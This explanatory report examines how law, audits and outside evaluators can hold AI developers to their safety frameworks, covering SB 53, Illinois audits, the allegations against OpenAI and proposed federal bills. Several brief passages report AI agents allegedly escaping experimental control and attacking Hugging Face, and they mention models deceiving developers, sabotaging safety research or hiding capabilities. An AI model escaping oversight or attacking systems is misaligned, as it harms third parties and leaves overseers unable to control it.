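Researchers could test whether weaker wording leads to weaker practice by checking whether companies still do what each of the 230 weakened commitments in *Silent Revision* used to require. OpenAI's tests with governments are one case where the practice continued. A harder case is Anthropic's former requirement to protect its model weights from states once a model could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic builds such a model without that level of security, the new wording will have allowed something the old policy prohibited, but the deletion will have mattered much less than its critics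 feared if the company reaches that level anyway.

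## Can law or outside auditors hold companies to their commitments?

Before 2026, an American developer that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. Since 1 January, California has been able to fine large developers for doing so. But the law binds a company only to the current text of its framework, which the company can weaken.

### What a company must do when it changes its framework

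The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define that term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so the company is the first to decide whether an edit counts.

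The EU's code of practice for AI developers sets a shorter deadline and requires slightly more. According to *Silent Revision*, companies that sign it must attach a changelog to each update to their safety framework, stating how and why it changed. They must also send the update within five business days to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees their models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025, though the EU's AI Act still applies to the company.

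New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

| Law or code | What a company must do after a change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Write a changelog and send the update to the AI Office within five business days | Applies to companies that signed |
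| New York's RAISE Act | Probably much the same as in California, whose law it now resembles | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Signed on 6 July 2026; framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028 |

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws amount to a national standard, because they are so alike and developers offer the same models everywhere. The laws differ more on the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only Illinois requires an independent audit. None of the laws' rules on revisions forbids a company from weakening a commitment.

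### How a company can comply and still promise less

Under SB 53, a company can weaken its safety framework if it publishes the new text with a justification. No official has to approve the change or judge whether the justification is sound, and the company then has to comply only with the new text. For example, suppose a company's framework requires it to pause training until its security is ready, and its next model is about to trigger that rule. The company could meet SB 53's requirements for revising a framework by deleting the rule and publishing the new text with a paragraph arguing that pausing alone would only help less careful competitors.

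The company could apparently release the model before anyone outside saw the new rule, because the 30 days start when the company makes the change. OpenAI's whole delay of Astra was shorter than 30 days. The company would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model, so an attentive reader might notice that something had changed.

Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. It published the new policy with a long explanation, which would probably have satisfied the law. The law may not have required that explanation, because Anthropic keeps a separate document for complying with SB 53. Zhu found that this document's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts. Readers therefore can't check whether the changelog describes the changes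 accurately.

A company with two documents can keep its more demanding promises in the voluntary one. It is uncertain whether the law would still apply to those promises. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both seem to fit that definition, so a court could decide that the law covers them too.

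The penalties are also small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework under SB 53. Illinois can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeat violation, or at most 0.6%. Even fines for several violations would cost a leading developer much less than delaying a model. Only the attorney general can sue for them, and SB 53 gives the state no power to block a release. The EU has stronger tools. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

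SB 53 probably holds companies to their commitments more by requiring accurate information than by imposing fines. It bans materially false statements about whether a company follows its framework. It also protects employees who work on safety if they report a violation to the attorney general, and requires companies to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These rules make it harder for a company to secretly ignore its framework, but they don't make it harder to change the framework openly.

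### The allegations against OpenAI

Within six weeks of California's new AI safety law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. In early February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach the High level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The group alleged that OpenAI released the model without safeguards that the framework requires at that level, Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). Those safeguards protect against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

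OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified it in the safety report it published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

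The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

Both readings may be defensible, but the timing counts against OpenAI. If a company can decide what its rule means on the day it releases the model, the rule doesn't constrain it much. Good faith might not have been a complete defence for OpenAI either, because SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

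No court has decided who was right. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and there is no public sign that it acted on this complaint.

#### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project made a simpler allegation about OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for SB 53. The framework commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law.

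This is harder for OpenAI to answer, because SB 53 requires a company to summarise the assessments it made under its framework when it releases a model. OpenAI should presumably have mentioned any tiers it assigned, and if it assigned none, it seems to have skipped something its framework promised. One could argue that the assessments OpenAI published under its older Preparedness Framework amount to the same thing, but the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI didn't ignore that risk, since it ran alignment tests on Astra, but without a tier, outsiders can't tell which safeguards the newer framework required.

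#### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over the attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

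The attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under the law, a company must report the loss of control of a model if it causes death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, though the legislative session was almost over.

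The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still be relevant, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

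These older laws may prove more useful than SB 53. The state is asking for an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. If the court accepts the argument about misleading assurances, other companies will also have to take care that their safety statements are true. But a court has to be able to tell that a statement was false, which is much easier when the promise is specific.

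### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes a small addition to existing laws. A developer would have to list each material change to its commitments, say whether the change strengthens or weakens the commitment, and let readers check the list against the text. SB 53 requires companies to justify revisions to their frameworks, but a justification may not identify what changed, and the requirement has brought no visible drop in silent changes.

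The duty would take very little effort. A company already knows what it is changing, and software can produce a marked-up copy in seconds. A marked-up copy alone, which Zhu thinks would be enough, doesn't quite meet the proposal's own standard, because it shows every edit without showing which ones matter. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced, the markup also left the direction of two material changes unclear. A company could also hide an important deletion among hundreds of trivial corrections. A marked-up copy with a short list of the material changes would be better than either alone.

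A list of changes to each company's framework would help auditors as much as the public. An auditor who checks a company only against its current framework accepts every earlier weakening as the new baseline. With the list, the auditor could see that the company had relaxed a rule three weeks before a release and ask why. In Europe, the AI Office could start making these lists itself, since it already receives each update.

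But the duty would only make weakened commitments visible. Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced the changes that the Index criticised most, so a complete list would have been more useful for exposing smaller changes, such as the loss of OpenAI's promise on government access.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

If the state can fine a company for breaking its promises, the company has a reason to promise less. Changing "will pause training" until its security is ready to "would strongly consider pausing" turns a promise the company could clearly break into one it almost can't. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that under SB 53 "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

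OpenAI's missing tiers show how a specific commitment can backfire. OpenAI promised tiers in four named categories, so its critics could quickly check whether it had kept its promise. If it had promised only to assess relevant risks as appropriate, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case. Lawyers who read about the dispute will probably advise other companies to use vaguer wording.

So far there is little evidence that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. Companies were already loosening their commitments before it took effect, and the pattern hardly changed afterwards. The fines are too small to give companies a strong reason to rewrite their frameworks. But investigations and lawsuits cost more, and California has started to use them, so the incentive may grow.

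A common proposal is for the law to set a minimum that every company must meet, however it words its own framework. California's legislature tried something like this in 2024 with a bill that would have required safety tests on some models before release. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Political support for regulation may have grown since then. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing with consistent benchmarks, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, now wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to impose a pause, The Next Web reports.

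A legal minimum would run into the same problem as the companies' own thresholds. If Anthropic's scientists can't tell whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, legislators can't easily write a rule that depends on the answer. A detailed rule could also be out of date within months.

Rules about procedure would be easier to write because legislators wouldn't have to know how dangerous any model is. The law could require someone outside the company to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. It could also require a company to publish a weaker rule 30 days before relying on it, instead of up to 30 days after adopting it. Advance notice wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment, but companies would find it much harder to drop a rule just as a model was about to trigger it.

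### Who can look inside, and what they can do about it

Courts and regulators usually act after something has gone wrong. Several newer arrangements would let outsiders check a company's work earlier, but most leave the company to decide whether to release a model.

| Arrangement | Who can see | Who can publish | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits (from 2028) | An auditor hired by the company | The company, which must publish a redacted report | The company |
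| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | METR, with narrow redactions by Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Four organisations, each within an agreed scope | The assessors, though OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | OpenAI |
| Proposed industry standards body | Presumably its own testers | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House Joint Commitment | Independent auditors and a committee of the company's board | No publication rule reported | The company |
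| Bills in Congress | Government or outside evaluators, depending on the bill | Depends on the final text | The government, if a bill passes |

#### Audits in Illinois

Of these checks, only the Illinois audit is already law. The details here come from the engrossed bill, which predates the signed act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, and any other material the audit reasonably requires. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

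These protections are sensible, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. Auditors also test companies only against "their own standards", as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) puts it, so a company with a vague framework should find it easier to pass. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill before it passed, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). Their support suggests that they expect the audits to be manageable.

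#### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have acted ahead of 2028. In September, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to check whether the companies keep their safety commitments, as Rubio-Licht reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

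OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, which could matter a lot if the delay lasted until after a release. METR now works inside both companies, so it may be able to tell whether one is falling behind the other's practice.

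An evaluator inside a company can learn things that people can't learn from reading its framework. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI employees raised concerns about the security of its models, and executives pressed for faster testing, according to company emails obtained by the New York Times and described in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An embedded evaluator might have heard those concerns months earlier and published them.

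Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does, METR can only report what it finds. Anthropic also invited METR in and could presumably end the arrangement. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants agreed ways of measuring risk, a way to report failed checks to the right outsiders, and an obligation to fix the problems evaluators find.

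#### The standards body and the Joint Commitment

An industry standards body could supply some of those tools. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

FINRA is a private organisation that can fine stockbrokers or ban them from the business. It has that power because US law requires most brokerage firms to join and a government agency supervises it. An AI body with the same legal backing could stop a company from releasing a model, but without that backing, a company that disliked its decision could leave.

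The White House chose a looser arrangement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in late September. It calls for independent audits and better internal controls. A committee of each company's board would review internal reports on those controls. Duball reports that the government announced no way to enforce the commitment, but President Trump called it "morally binding".

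That makes it similar to the voluntary commitments of 2023, for which Wang and colleagues found public evidence only about half the time. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the new text "a start". Someone might still enforce it indirectly, since a company that falsely claimed to keep the commitment could face a lawsuit for deception, much as OpenAI now does in California. The Federal Trade Commission would normally handle such cases at the federal level, but Duball notes that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with AI's misuse.

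#### Congress

A federal law could change who decides. As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards. OpenAI backed the proposal in September, when it would have required developers to embed outside evaluators, according to Rubio-Licht.
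- **The MONITOR Act** would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The MONITOR Act would go furthest towards replacing the old pause commitments, because a company couldn't clear a model for release by rewriting its own rules. The Act's success would depend largely on whether officials could judge a model faster and better than its developer. The power to block a release would also take effect later in a model's development than the original pledges, such as Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop training. A company that has finished training a dangerous model can still use it internally or have it stolen.

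None of the three bills is law, and Trump opposes federal legislation. Congress could also weaken existing rules. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Trump has also threatened to challenge such laws in court, though by June the White House had given no sign of having done so, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

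The federal government has already stopped one release without a new law. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5, then lifted them after the company added more safeguards, according to a video summary published with Zimmermann's article. Neither SB 53 nor any embedded evaluator could have forced that suspension. But the government was not enforcing a promise Anthropic had made, and it had published no threshold that other companies could use to predict when they would be treated the same way.
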